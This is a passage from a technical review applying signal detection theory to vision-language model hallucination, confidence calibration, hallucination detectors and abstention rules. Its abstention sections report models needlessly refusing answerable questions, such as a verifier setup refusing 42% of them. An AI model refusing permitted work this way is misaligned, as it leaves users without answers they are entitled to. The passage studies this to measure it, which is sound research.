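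This curve is a less exact standard than a threshold on an answer score, because models don't name objects strictly in order of evidence. The original model did somewhat better than the curve when asked for a brief description, so the remaining gains may be slightly overstated. But removing the objects the original model was least sure of did worse than stopping early, so a threshold on the model's confidence doesn't explain those gains.

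Lee also found direct evidence that RLAIF-V uses the image better. Lee gave each trained model the original model's captions and measured how much training had changed the probability of each object word. For RLAIF-V, training lowered the log-probability of invented objects by 4.2 more than that of real ones, but this gap was only 0.85 with the wrong image attached. The other three models had much smaller gaps, which were no larger with the right image than with the wrong one. CHAIR-DPO's remaining advantage might therefore come from avoiding types of objects that models often invent, whatever the image shows.

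Making RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer captions recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already named. The original model's captions named about half of the missing objects. Lee added the ones the original model was most confident about to the trained models' captions. With RLAIF-V, this restored nearly all the coverage and still left fewer invented objects than the original model had at the same coverage. With CHAIR-DPO and CSR, it had no clear advantage over stopping the original model early.

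### Remedies that may improve discrimination

In Zhou's construction study, a correction that used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's spatial readout outperformed the threshold curve. The correction shifted the model's activations away from "hazard" only when the readout indicated that the worker was far from the excavator.

| Method | H | Far workers correctly called safe (1 − F) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
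| Unmodified model | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| New threshold with the same hit rate as the correction | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Best threshold | | | 0.65 |
| Correction guided by the readout | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Same correction applied to every image | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Without the readout, the same correction did no better than a new threshold, and neither did switching off attention heads or individual neurons. Removing one group of heads cleared 15 percentage points more of the far images but lowered the hit rate by 10 points, the same trade-off a stricter threshold would have produced.

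The guided correction works because the readout adds information missing from the answer score. Using the readout's prediction alone would have been even better (0.75). Because the readout failed on ordinary photographs, the correction would probably fail there too. In InternVL3.5-8B, no dose Zhou tried changed any answer.

Another method, *CAST* (2026), steers attention within the model, and its paper reports complete counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On POPE's popular split, d' rose from 2.23 to 2.45 and c from −0.21 to +0.18. On the random split, d' rose from 2.36 to 2.68 and c from −0.06 to +0.26. The paper describes this as reducing a bias towards "Yes", but the hit rates fell by less than they normally would from a stricter threshold alone, so discrimination also seems to have improved over the paper's baseline.

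That baseline is unusually poor. Its false-alarm rate on the random split was 0.13, compared with 0.02 in Yin and colleagues' greedy run of the same model. It also had 1,340 hits on one split and 1,360 on the other, although both use the same present objects, which suggests some randomness in the answers. On the random split, CAST's hit and false-alarm rates were 0.86 and 0.06, close to the forced-"Yes" rule's 0.84 and 0.05. On the popular split, CAST did slightly better than that rule, but most of its gain could be due to the weak baseline.

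Higher resolution and cropping could improve discrimination more directly, because they give the encoder more detail about a small object, but the published evidence is thin. In Zhou's two runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, d' was only 0.09 higher at the higher resolution, less than the standard error of either estimate (about 0.1). Cropping reduced misses in DO-Bench, but there were no crops of absent objects, so a tighter crop might just have lowered the models' threshold for answering "Yes".

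Training on matched present and absent examples is promising because a model can't do well by always answering "No". *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training on about 160,000 POPE-style questions, with two "Yes" and two "No" questions per image. Adding supervision on object locations raised POPE accuracy more than training on the answers alone. The extra supervision also helped when the training data came from a different task, whereas ordinary training on that task lowered POPE accuracy. Without yes-rates, though, we can't tell how much of either gain came from d'.

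*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) tests models on photographs from their own training data with an object masked out. The models often answered "Yes" to questions about the missing object, and they hallucinated more on images they had seen in training than on new ones. Its remedy, Obliviate, updates about 2% of a model's parameters to weaken associations learned in training, and it reduced hallucination in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. To show better discrimination, Obliviate would also have to preserve the hit rate on the unmasked originals.

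Gains from training may not transfer to other tasks. When Dong and colleagues trained four text models on FLIPACT's correct answers, accuracy on new FLIPACT questions rose by 17 to 24 points, and sensitivity (d') rose in every model. On other benchmarks, d' rose in some cases and fell in others, and the changes were no larger than those from training on shuffled answers. A multimodal model trained on POPE-style questions about MSCOCO photographs could also improve on POPE without getting better at recognising when a dam or a leopard is missing from an unfamiliar picture.

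## Calibration: when confidence can serve as evidence

A threshold works on any score that rises with the evidence, but the person setting it will want the score to be a meaningful probability. If a model reports a fracture with 90% confidence, a doctor will want to know whether such reports are right nine times in ten. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Discrimination, applied to confidence, is the tendency to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A model can have one without the other, and neither determines how much confidence should be enough to act on.

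Suppose three systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. The constant system assigns 70% confidence to every answer. The sorting system assigns 90% to 60 of its answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other 40, of which 16 are right. The overconfident system has the same two groups of answers but assigns them 99% and 80%. A user acts on every answer that has been assigned at least 75% confidence.

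| | Constant | Sorting | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Answers acted on | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong answers acted on | 0 | 6 | 30 |

The constant system is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold, because any threshold accepts all of them or none. The overconfident system's numbers are too high to take literally, but raising its threshold to 90% would select the same 60 answers as the sorting system does.

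### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

**ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|**

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method for training multimodal models to state their confidence more accurately, uses ten bins. For the overconfident system, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.40, or about 0.21. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports AUROC, because a model can get a perfect ECE by always stating a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

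The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If every answer in a group has the same confidence, the score splits into three terms:

**Brier score = reliability − resolution + r(1 − r)**

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, r, and it grows as confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The last term depends only on r and is 0.21 for all three systems. The sorting system has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.06, for a score of 0.15. The overconfident system has the same resolution, but its reliability of 0.069 makes its total score slightly worse than the constant system's, so ranking by the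 total alone would favor the system whose confidence carries no information.

### Correcting probabilities without changing the ranking

Poor calibration is often easy to repair. Platt scaling fits two numbers, w and v, to labelled examples and converts an answer score S into a probability:

**p = 1/(1 + e^−(wS + v))**

Temperature scaling is the special case in which v is zero and w is 1/T, where T is the temperature.

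Model A's unscaled probability is 50% at a score of 0, but an object with that score is present only 27% of the time. This is because, with model A's two bell curves (means of −1 and +3, standard deviations of 2) and equal numbers of present and absent objects, the true log-odds of presence at score S are S − 1. Platt scaling with w = 1 and v = −1 corrects the probabilities. Answering "yes" above 50% then puts the threshold at a score of 1, the stricter threshold that model A needed.

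Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it maps a score of 0 to 50% at every temperature. Neither method changes the order of the scores (as long as w is positive), so the ROC curve and the AUROC stay the same. With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling preserves the model's top-ranked answer to each question but can slightly change how the questions rank by confidence. It adjusts the confidence of answers already given, unlike the sampling temperature that Cacioli varied.

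### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A program with access to a model's token probabilities can estimate the model's confidence by averaging them over the answer. Without that access, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 photographs of food, with four possible dishes for each. The models received a clean version of each photograph and 18 degraded versions, such as blurred or darkened ones.

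| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The first model is a real example of the constant system. Its stated confidence stayed near 90%, about equal to its accuracy, so its ECE was excellent, at 0.011. Its token probabilities had a worse ECE, 0.053, but separated right answers from wrong ones far better. Storing the small model's parameters in 4 bits to save memory barely lowered its accuracy but reduced the AUROC of its token probabilities by 0.15.

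These AUROCs are less reliable than they appear because, with 100 images and accuracy this high, many conditions produced only a few wrong answers. The models are also small and date from 2024.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open and 6 proprietary models, including some from late 2026. Before a model answered any questions, they showed it two examples of one kind of visual task and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would get right. The open models predicted 84% accuracy on average and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5's prediction was 18 percentage points too low.

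GPT-6.1 Terra's predicted accuracy averaged 86%, close to its actual 87%. But its lowest prediction was for finding small details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. Training models to predict their own accuracy improved calibration much more than discrimination. Their predictions moved closer to their overall accuracy, but still identified the harder of two unfamiliar kinds of task only 48% to 68% of the time.

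Token probabilities did better once the models began answering. Kim and Moon averaged them over five questions of each kind and compared the result with the model's accuracy, after removing what the other models' accuracy predicted. The correlation was 0.26, against 0.12 for the predictions made in advance. The confidence that models stated after each answer showed little of this relationship. The 0.26 correlation is modest, but it concerns only weaknesses specific to one model, which are harder to detect than difficulties that all models share.

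Stated confidence might also be well calibrated without depending on the model's reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) proposes testing this directly by corrupting the visual details, the reasoning or the answer in a good solution and checking whether the stated confidence falls.

### Agreement across samples

Another approach is to ask for several answers and count how many agree. For a yes/no question, this roughly measures the token probability. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will output it in about eight of ten samples, with a standard error of 1.3. Sampling is more useful when the probabilities are hidden, or when the answers are long enough to differ in meaning.

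Agreement between answers is poor evidence that they are correct when the model keeps making the same mistake. *DOUBT*, a hallucination detection method motivated by this problem, attributes the repeated errors to models whose visual part is weaker than their language part. These models produce similar wrong answers and so appear trustworthy. Earlier results also suggest that agreement can be unreliable. About 70% of the invented objects in Zheng and colleagues' study reappeared under different prompts, and agreement across samples had an AUROC of only 0.61 in Miah and colleagues' test of unsuitable images.

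*DOUBT* first prompts the model to list the objects it recognises, then to reason from that list. It uses a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve for directions instead of numbers, to measure how tightly the responses cluster. This measure is meant to be steadier than older ones when there are few samples, but no measure of agreement can expose a mistake that every sample repeats. Listing the objects first might expose such a mistake if it leads the model to look again before it answers.

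Another option is to vary the question. *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (2025) asks the model several questions about its claims, then scores each claim by how well the answers agree or by the model's own confidence in them.

### Detecting invented objects in captions

Confidence can also come from an internal readout. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) trains a readout to estimate the probability that each object named in a caption is in the image. The readout uses the model's attention weights and token probabilities, along with where the object's name appears in the caption, how often it recurs, and whether this is its first mention.

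Those three facts can make attention misleading. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, real objects received more image attention than invented ones on average, and some earlier detectors relied on this difference. But at most individual positions in the caption, invented objects received as much image attention as real ones or more. Attention to the image declines as a caption goes on, and real objects tend to come earlier.

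Averaging across caption positions can reverse a comparison, as a made-up example shows. Suppose attention early in a caption is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for invented ones, and later in the caption it is 0.10 for real objects and 0.12 for invented ones. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of invented ones appear early, the overall averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Invented objects get more attention both early and late but less overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

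HaloProbe therefore has two parts. The first estimates a probability f that the object is real, after training on data in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position. The second estimates g, the actual share of real objects among mentions with the same position and repetition. The two combine as follows:

**p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))**

This is the same as adding the log-odds of f and g. Suppose the internal evidence leans slightly against an object, with f = 0.4. Early in a caption, where g might be 0.95, the object is still 93% likely to be real. Later, where g might be 0.6, it is only 50% likely.

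| Information available to HaloProbe | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Position, repetition and first mention | 83.9% | 0.82 |
| The same, with token probabilities | 84.4% | 0.83 |
| The same, with attention instead of token probabilities | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| Everything | 90.0% | 0.94 |

Calling every object real gives 84.6% accuracy because invented objects are rare, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector finds them. Adding token probabilities to the caption's layout barely improved detection, and they helped much less than on the food questions. Attention was far more useful, provided that the readout received each layer and head separately instead of a single average.

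Balancing the training data had the same effect as changing the threshold. On ordinary captions, it lowered the first part's accuracy from 89.8% to 87.2%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.92. On a test set balanced by position, it raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, and the AUROC again hardly changed.

The high AUROC depends partly on invented objects appearing late in captions, as they usually do. For invented objects near the start of a caption and real ones near the end, the full method was only 62.3% accurate, compared with 52.7% for a readout trained without the two-part design. HaloProbe's 3-point AUROC lead over the best competing method is also approximate, because Zohrabi and colleagues took the competitors' results from other papers, which used different images.

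The detector worked well as a filter. When GPT-5 removed the objects the detector flagged from LLaVA's captions, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. F1 stayed at about 75, so the drop can't have come just from deleting a great many real objects.

*HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar readout on 74 features, including agreement between layers, concentration of attention, and trends in token probability. The readout also receives each phrase's position in the text, so it needs the same check for how much of its performance comes from position alone.

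### Detecting invented sounds

Attention is an equally poor guide in audio. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that Audio Flamingo 3 gave about as much total attention to the recording when it named a sound that wasn't there as when it named one that was. But the attention could fall on different moments, and the model's representations at those moments were informative.

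Their detector finds the points in the recording that the model attended to most as it named a sound. It compares the activations there with a bank of activations from written captions of other recordings. Each of the closest captions that describes the same kind of sound counts as a vote for that sound, and the detector flags any sound with too few votes. It needs no training, although the researchers chose its settings using 200 labelled clips from each collection.

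Audio Flamingo 3 invented 38.7% of the sounds it named in AudioSet recordings. The detector caught 66% of these inventions, and 86% of its flags were correct. Sun and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of inventions caught. Chance on this measure is the share of sounds that are invented, not 0.5. The detector scored 0.79, compared with 0.58 for the best baseline, which used the model's uncertainty about its words, and 0.47 for total attention. It scored 0.61 with Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.50 with Step-Audio 2 mini, still ahead of every baseline.

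To correct a description, the researchers silenced the parts of the recording linked to flagged sounds and ran the model again. On AudioSet, Audio Flamingo 3's rate of invented sounds fell from 22.7% to 14.9%, and its coverage of real sounds rose slightly, from 31.8% to 34.1%. For Step-Audio 2 mini, the rate of invented sounds barely fell, and coverage dropped by nearly three percentage points.

### Judging one's own answers

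Signal detection theory can treat confidence as a second decision, about whether the first was right. The signal is a right answer and the noise is a wrong one. A right answer given with high confidence is a second-order hit, and a wrong one is a second-order false alarm. With a confidence cut-off of 75%, the sorting system has a second-order hit rate of 54/70 (0.77) and a second-order false-alarm rate of 6/30 (0.20).

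Both rates are needed here too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 80% of questions right and always says it knows the answer. It would seem to judge its own knowledge correctly 80% of the time, but its second-order hit and false-alarm rates are both 100%.

The area under the second-order ROC curve, AUROC₂, is the AUROC for right against wrong answers in the tables above. Comparing it between models can be unfair, because it depends on how well the model does the original task. Take an observer with two bell curves of equal width, equal numbers of present and absent items, and a neutral threshold. If its confidence is simply the distance of the evidence from the threshold, then

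**AUROC₂ = [Φ(d'/√2) − Φ(d'/2)²] / [2 Φ(d'/2) Φ(−d'/2)]**

This gives 0.80 for a d' of 1.97 and 0.66 for a d' of 0.99. Both observers use their evidence perfectly, but the one with the higher d' has more of it.

Meta-d' corrects for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by the actual d'. For example, a model with a d' of 1.97 and a confidence AUROC₂ of 0.66 would have a meta-d' of 0.99 and an M-ratio of 0.5. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio below 1 means that the confidence is less informative than the evidence allows, and a ratio above 1 means that it draws on information that did not determine the answer.

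*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. Each estimate used at least 10,000 sentences. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings reflected much, but never all, of the evidence behind the judgments. GPT-5's AUROC₂ rose and fell with its d' from task to task, while its M-ratio did not change significantly. In one comparison across models and tasks, AUROC₂ and M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders.

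Meta-d' requires a first decision between two alternatives, which open questions don't provide. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore withdrew the M-ratios (meta-d'/d') reported in an earlier version. Both measures had been computed from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The corrected paper reports AUROC₂ values of 0.76 to 0.85 for four small text models. It also fixes a scoring program that had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. After that fix, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative of the four ranked third.

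Confidence can also be fairly informative in harder text tasks. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC₂ of about 0.87. Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about five points, but conflicting information had no significant effect. The format of the task can matter more than its difficulty. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, a small Gemma 3 model classified words as its own or the user's. The association between its confidence and its accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.77 when it completed all the steps in one turn and −0.28 when the same steps took four turns.

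No published study seems to have measured meta-d' for multimodal models. POPE would suit such a study because its questions already have two alternatives, so an experimenter would only need to add a confidence rating. That rating would have to be separate from the score that the model's "yes" or "no" depends on, since reusing the score would push the M-ratio towards 1 regardless of how well the model could assess its own answers. Stated confidence or a readout of the model's activations would test that ability. With a readout, the M-ratio might exceed 1 where the activations hold information that the answer leaves out.

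### When base rates or image quality change

Calibration measured under one set of conditions holds only under similar ones. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate when half of the objects it is asked about are present, and a new user asks about objects that are present only 10% of the time. If the objects are otherwise no harder to recognise, the ROC curve stays the same, but every probability is now too high. Subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from the log-odds fully corrects this, so a reported 80% becomes 31%. HaloProbe's formula makes the same kind of correction separately for each position in a caption. If the new absent objects are also stronger lures, the AUROC falls too, and subtracting a constant cannot restore it.

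Base rates affect detectors in the same way. The published figures for Audio Flamingo 3 on AudioSet imply that the sound detector wrongly flagged about 6.5% of real sounds. If only 2.7% of the sounds the model named were invented, and the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 22% of its flags would be correct instead of 86%. The model's inventions were that rare in a second collection, DCASE2019. With settings chosen for that collection, 75% of the detector's flags were correct, but there were apparently only 19 invented sounds. The detector caught nine of them and the attention baseline caught seven.

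Poor images are harder to correct for, because they can change the accuracy, the calibration and the ranking together. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) darkened the food photographs until Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance. The model's stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%, and its average token probability fell by 6 points. Both confidence measures had an ECE above 0.6, and the AUROC of the token probabilities dropped from 0.92 to 0.62.

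Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worsened calibration in severe darkness. A temperature of 0.5 raised confidence on clean images from about 90% to about 99%, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. It also raised confidence in severe darkness, where the ECE increased from 0.650 to 0.756.

The size of this collapse is uncertain. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the same model under the same darkening still got 60% of the answers right. That study also suggests that darkening affects larger models less. Ferdous set a token-probability cut-off so that 90% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to clean images passed. When the images were severely darkened, only 39% passed, and none of those were wrong.

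Models are also poor at predicting how much difficult conditions will reduce their accuracy. Kim and Moon found that most open models overestimated the effect of blur and occlusion but underestimated the effect of crowding. Of the 27 open models, 22 predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three.

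## Abstention as a third response

A model with a single threshold must answer "yes" or "no" even when its evidence is almost exactly at the threshold. With two thresholds, it can answer "yes" above the upper one, "no" below the lower one, and "I can't tell" in the band between them. The right width for that band depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

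**p − λ(1 − p)**

This is more than zero, and therefore better than abstaining, only when

**p > λ/(1 + λ)**

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejected cases in a pattern recognition system. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If λ is 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, so it has no reason to abstain on a yes/no question. If λ is 3, it needs 75% confidence, and if λ is 9, it needs 90%.

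For model A, whose log-odds of presence at answer score S are S − 1, the band runs from 1 − ln λ to 1 + ln λ. The band is −0.1 to 2.1 when λ is 3, and −1.2 to 3.2 when λ is 9. The table shows the results of Chow's rule for models A and C on 1,000 questions, half of them about present objects. These results assume accurate probabilities and use d' values rounded to 2 and 1.

| λ | Confidence needed | Model A: right / wrong / abstained | Model C: right / wrong / abstained |
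|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 841 / 159 / 0 | 691 / 309 / 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 674 / 61 / 265 | 275 / 55 / 670 |
| 9 | 90% | 461 / 18 / 521 | 45 / 3 / 952 |

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the same rule with a penalty of c for abstaining, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The two versions agree when c = 1/(1 + λ). If c is 0.2, a model should say "yes" when the probability of presence is above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of possible answers, which is to abstain unless the most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c.

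Probabilities therefore need to be accurate mainly near the edges of the band, where errors can lower the score substantially. The overconfident system from the discussion of calibration gave 80% confidence to answers that were right 40% of the time. With λ at 3, it would give all of those answers and lose an average of 1.4 points on each.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. When λ is 3, model A has a coverage of 73% and a selective risk of 8%, while model C has a coverage of 33% and a selective risk of 17%. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible width of the band. If confidence is informative, selective risk falls as coverage falls.

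Selective risk falls faster with abstention when a model discriminates well, and a model with poor evidence has to abstain on almost every question to make the risk low. To bring selective risk down to 10%, model A can still answer 81% of the questions, but model C can answer only 11%. At a selective risk of 5%, model A answers 57% and keeps 537 of its 841 right answers, while model C answers less than 2% and keeps 17 of its 691.

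### Two reasons to abstain

A model may be unsure whether a blurred shape is a dog, although a viewer with better vision could tell. If someone shows it a photograph of the front of a house and asks what colour the back door is, it can't tell from the photograph, however well it sees.

Recognising unanswerable questions is a separate detection task. The signal is a question that cannot be answered from the input. Abstaining on such a question is a hit, while abstaining on an answerable one is a false alarm, or needless refusal. Confidence in an answer may be poor evidence for this task, because a model can be confident about details that the input doesn't show, such as the colour of a back door.

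Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five text-only models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A readout of the models' confidence in their answers barely separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.67. A readout of their activations reached 0.97 to 0.99 and correctly grouped the answerable questions that the models got wrong with those they got right. Much of that success came from wording, since a simple count of the words in each question reached 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption, word counts reached only 0.59, while the activation readouts fell to 0.69 to 0.73 and the confidence readouts to 0.50 to 0.58.

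Wagner also told two of the models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In the table, a challenge to a false assumption counts as a hit, and a challenge to a sound question counts as a false alarm.

| Model and method | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, always given the instruction | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, given it only when the readout is low | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
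| Qwen2.5-7B, always given the instruction | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, given it only when the readout is low | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Llama challenged no questions without the instruction, but with it challenged sound questions almost as often as questions with false premises, even denying that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The instruction mostly shifted the model's threshold for objecting. The readout added information, although Llama's gain is less than two standard errors with 120 questions of each type.

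### Questions that the input cannot settle

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built MM-AQA, a multimodal test with 2,079 items. Of these, 553 are based on university-level science questions with images and 1,526 on questions about long documents. A little under half of all the items are unanswerable. The researchers made the unanswerable items from answerable questions by changing the evidence each one depended on. They masked or blurred part of an image, hid a page, altered numbers, added a contradictory caption, or rewrote the question to ask for something that was not there. Two multimodal models checked the results, and people reviewed a sample of 400.

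Under standard prompts, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B abstained on only 1% to 5% of the unanswerable science questions. On documents, Claude abstained 17% of the time and the other two models 2% to 4%. The researchers also tried a prompt that stated consequences for wrong answers, and a system in which a verifier agent could replace the first agent's answer with "I don't know".

The published abstention rates also yield the rate of needless refusals. In the results for documents below, abstaining is the positive response, so a positive c means reluctance to abstain.

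| Model and setting | H | F | d' | c | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 0.17 | 0.02 | 1.2 | +1.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about errors | 0.71 | 0.09 | 1.9 | +0.4 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a verifier | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 46% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | +2.3 | 63% |
| GPT-5, warned about errors | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.6 | +0.7 | 61% |
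| GPT-5, with a verifier | 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.3 | +0.2 | 56% |

The warning made both models abstain far more often and lowered their share of correct answers by only about two percentage points. It also raised d', perhaps because the models checked the evidence more carefully, but GPT-5's d' under the standard prompt is based on about five needless refusals. The verifier caught more unanswerable questions but did not discriminate as well as the warned models, and Claude's version refused 42% of the questions it should have answered. Adding up to three rounds of debate between the two agents brought no consistent improvement.

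Simple confidence thresholds also beat the standard prompt. When Claude rated its confidence from 1 to 5, the best cut-off for documents caught 77% of the unanswerable questions, and Claude still answered 60% of the answerable ones correctly. Claude was confident on nearly all the science questions, and the best cut-off caught under 6% of the unanswerable ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the test questions themselves. Asking Claude to first reason about whether the evidence was available worked much better on the science questions. It caught 63% of the unanswerable ones with no loss of correct answers.

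The results depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the evidence. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 86% of the document questions whose evidence had been removed, but on only 38% of those with contradictory evidence, where it tended to reconcile the contradiction and answer. It noticed the problem in 79% of the science questions rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but in only 26% of those with a masked or cropped image. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when the gap is explicit, such as a missing page, and try to recover an answer when damaged evidence is still visible.

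### Recognising a gap and answering anyway

Blurring images or hiding pages leaves visible traces, so *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) uses unedited photographs. Its unanswerable questions are about details that the photographs don't show. He and Chen removed questions whose wording alone revealed whether they were answerable, leaving 1,852, half of them answerable. A manual check of 100 test items found 93% of the annotations accurate.

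Eight open and three closed models were tested in two ways. In one, the model received only the question. In the other, it had to say whether the question was answerable.

| Models and task | Unanswerable questions recognised (H) | Answerable questions rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, answering directly | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Open models, asked to judge | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Closed models, answering directly | 0.16 | 0.02 |
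| Closed models, asked to judge | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Miah and colleagues found the same pattern with unsuitable images. The closed models wrongly rejected almost a third of the answerable questions, so a system that used these judgments to decide when to answer would leave those questions unanswered.

The information is present in the activations even when the model isn't asked for a judgment. He and Chen found the direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's activations that best separated the two kinds of question while the model was judging. That direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.92 during judgment and 0.90 when the model was answering directly. They suggest that this information has little influence on the response because ordinary training so consistently rewards answering.

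### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, applied one to claims such as "there is a dog in the image". The score for each claim was how much its log-probability fell when a black image replaced the real one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled claims of the kind the system will meet.
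2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted claims and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the true error rate.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose limit is below the target. If there is none, abstain on everything.

With a 90% confidence level, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target is at most 10%. The guarantee applies to the average error rate among accepted claims, not to any particular claim or type of object. Showing that a single threshold meets a 5% target requires at least 45 accepted claims, even if none of them is wrong. Considering 17 thresholds requires a stricter test of each, which raises the minimum to 101.

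The guarantee assumes that new claims come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In one test with equal numbers of true and false claims, LLaVA-1.5-7B could assert only 18% of the claims at a selective risk of 5%. Half of the claims were false and should have been rejected, but the model still asserted only about a third of the true ones. If just 10% of the claims had been true and the hit and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, the selective risk would have been about 32%.

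Better discrimination increases coverage, as Xu and colleagues showed with LLaVA on POPE's lures. They set thresholds to target a 10% selective risk, but for this comparison they used a less strict procedure without the full guarantee.

| Absent objects | AUROC | Claims asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 28% |
| Popular | 0.77 | 6% |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 3% |

Instead of abstaining on a doubtful claim, a system can examine the image again. Xu and colleagues gave the model five enlarged crops of the image and kept the highest score. On a larger set of claims, with the full guarantee and a 10% target for the error rate, this raised coverage from 23% to 32%. With a 5% target, coverage fell from 14% to 6%, because choosing among more settings requires stricter limits. The threshold must also be recalibrated on the new scores, because crops raise the scores of some false claims too.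 With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data.

The method also worked on claims from the model's own captions, about 21% of which were false. Looking again raised guaranteed coverage at the 10% target from 24% to 34%. At the 5% target, the method could not certify any claims, with or without looking again.

### Training a model to abstain

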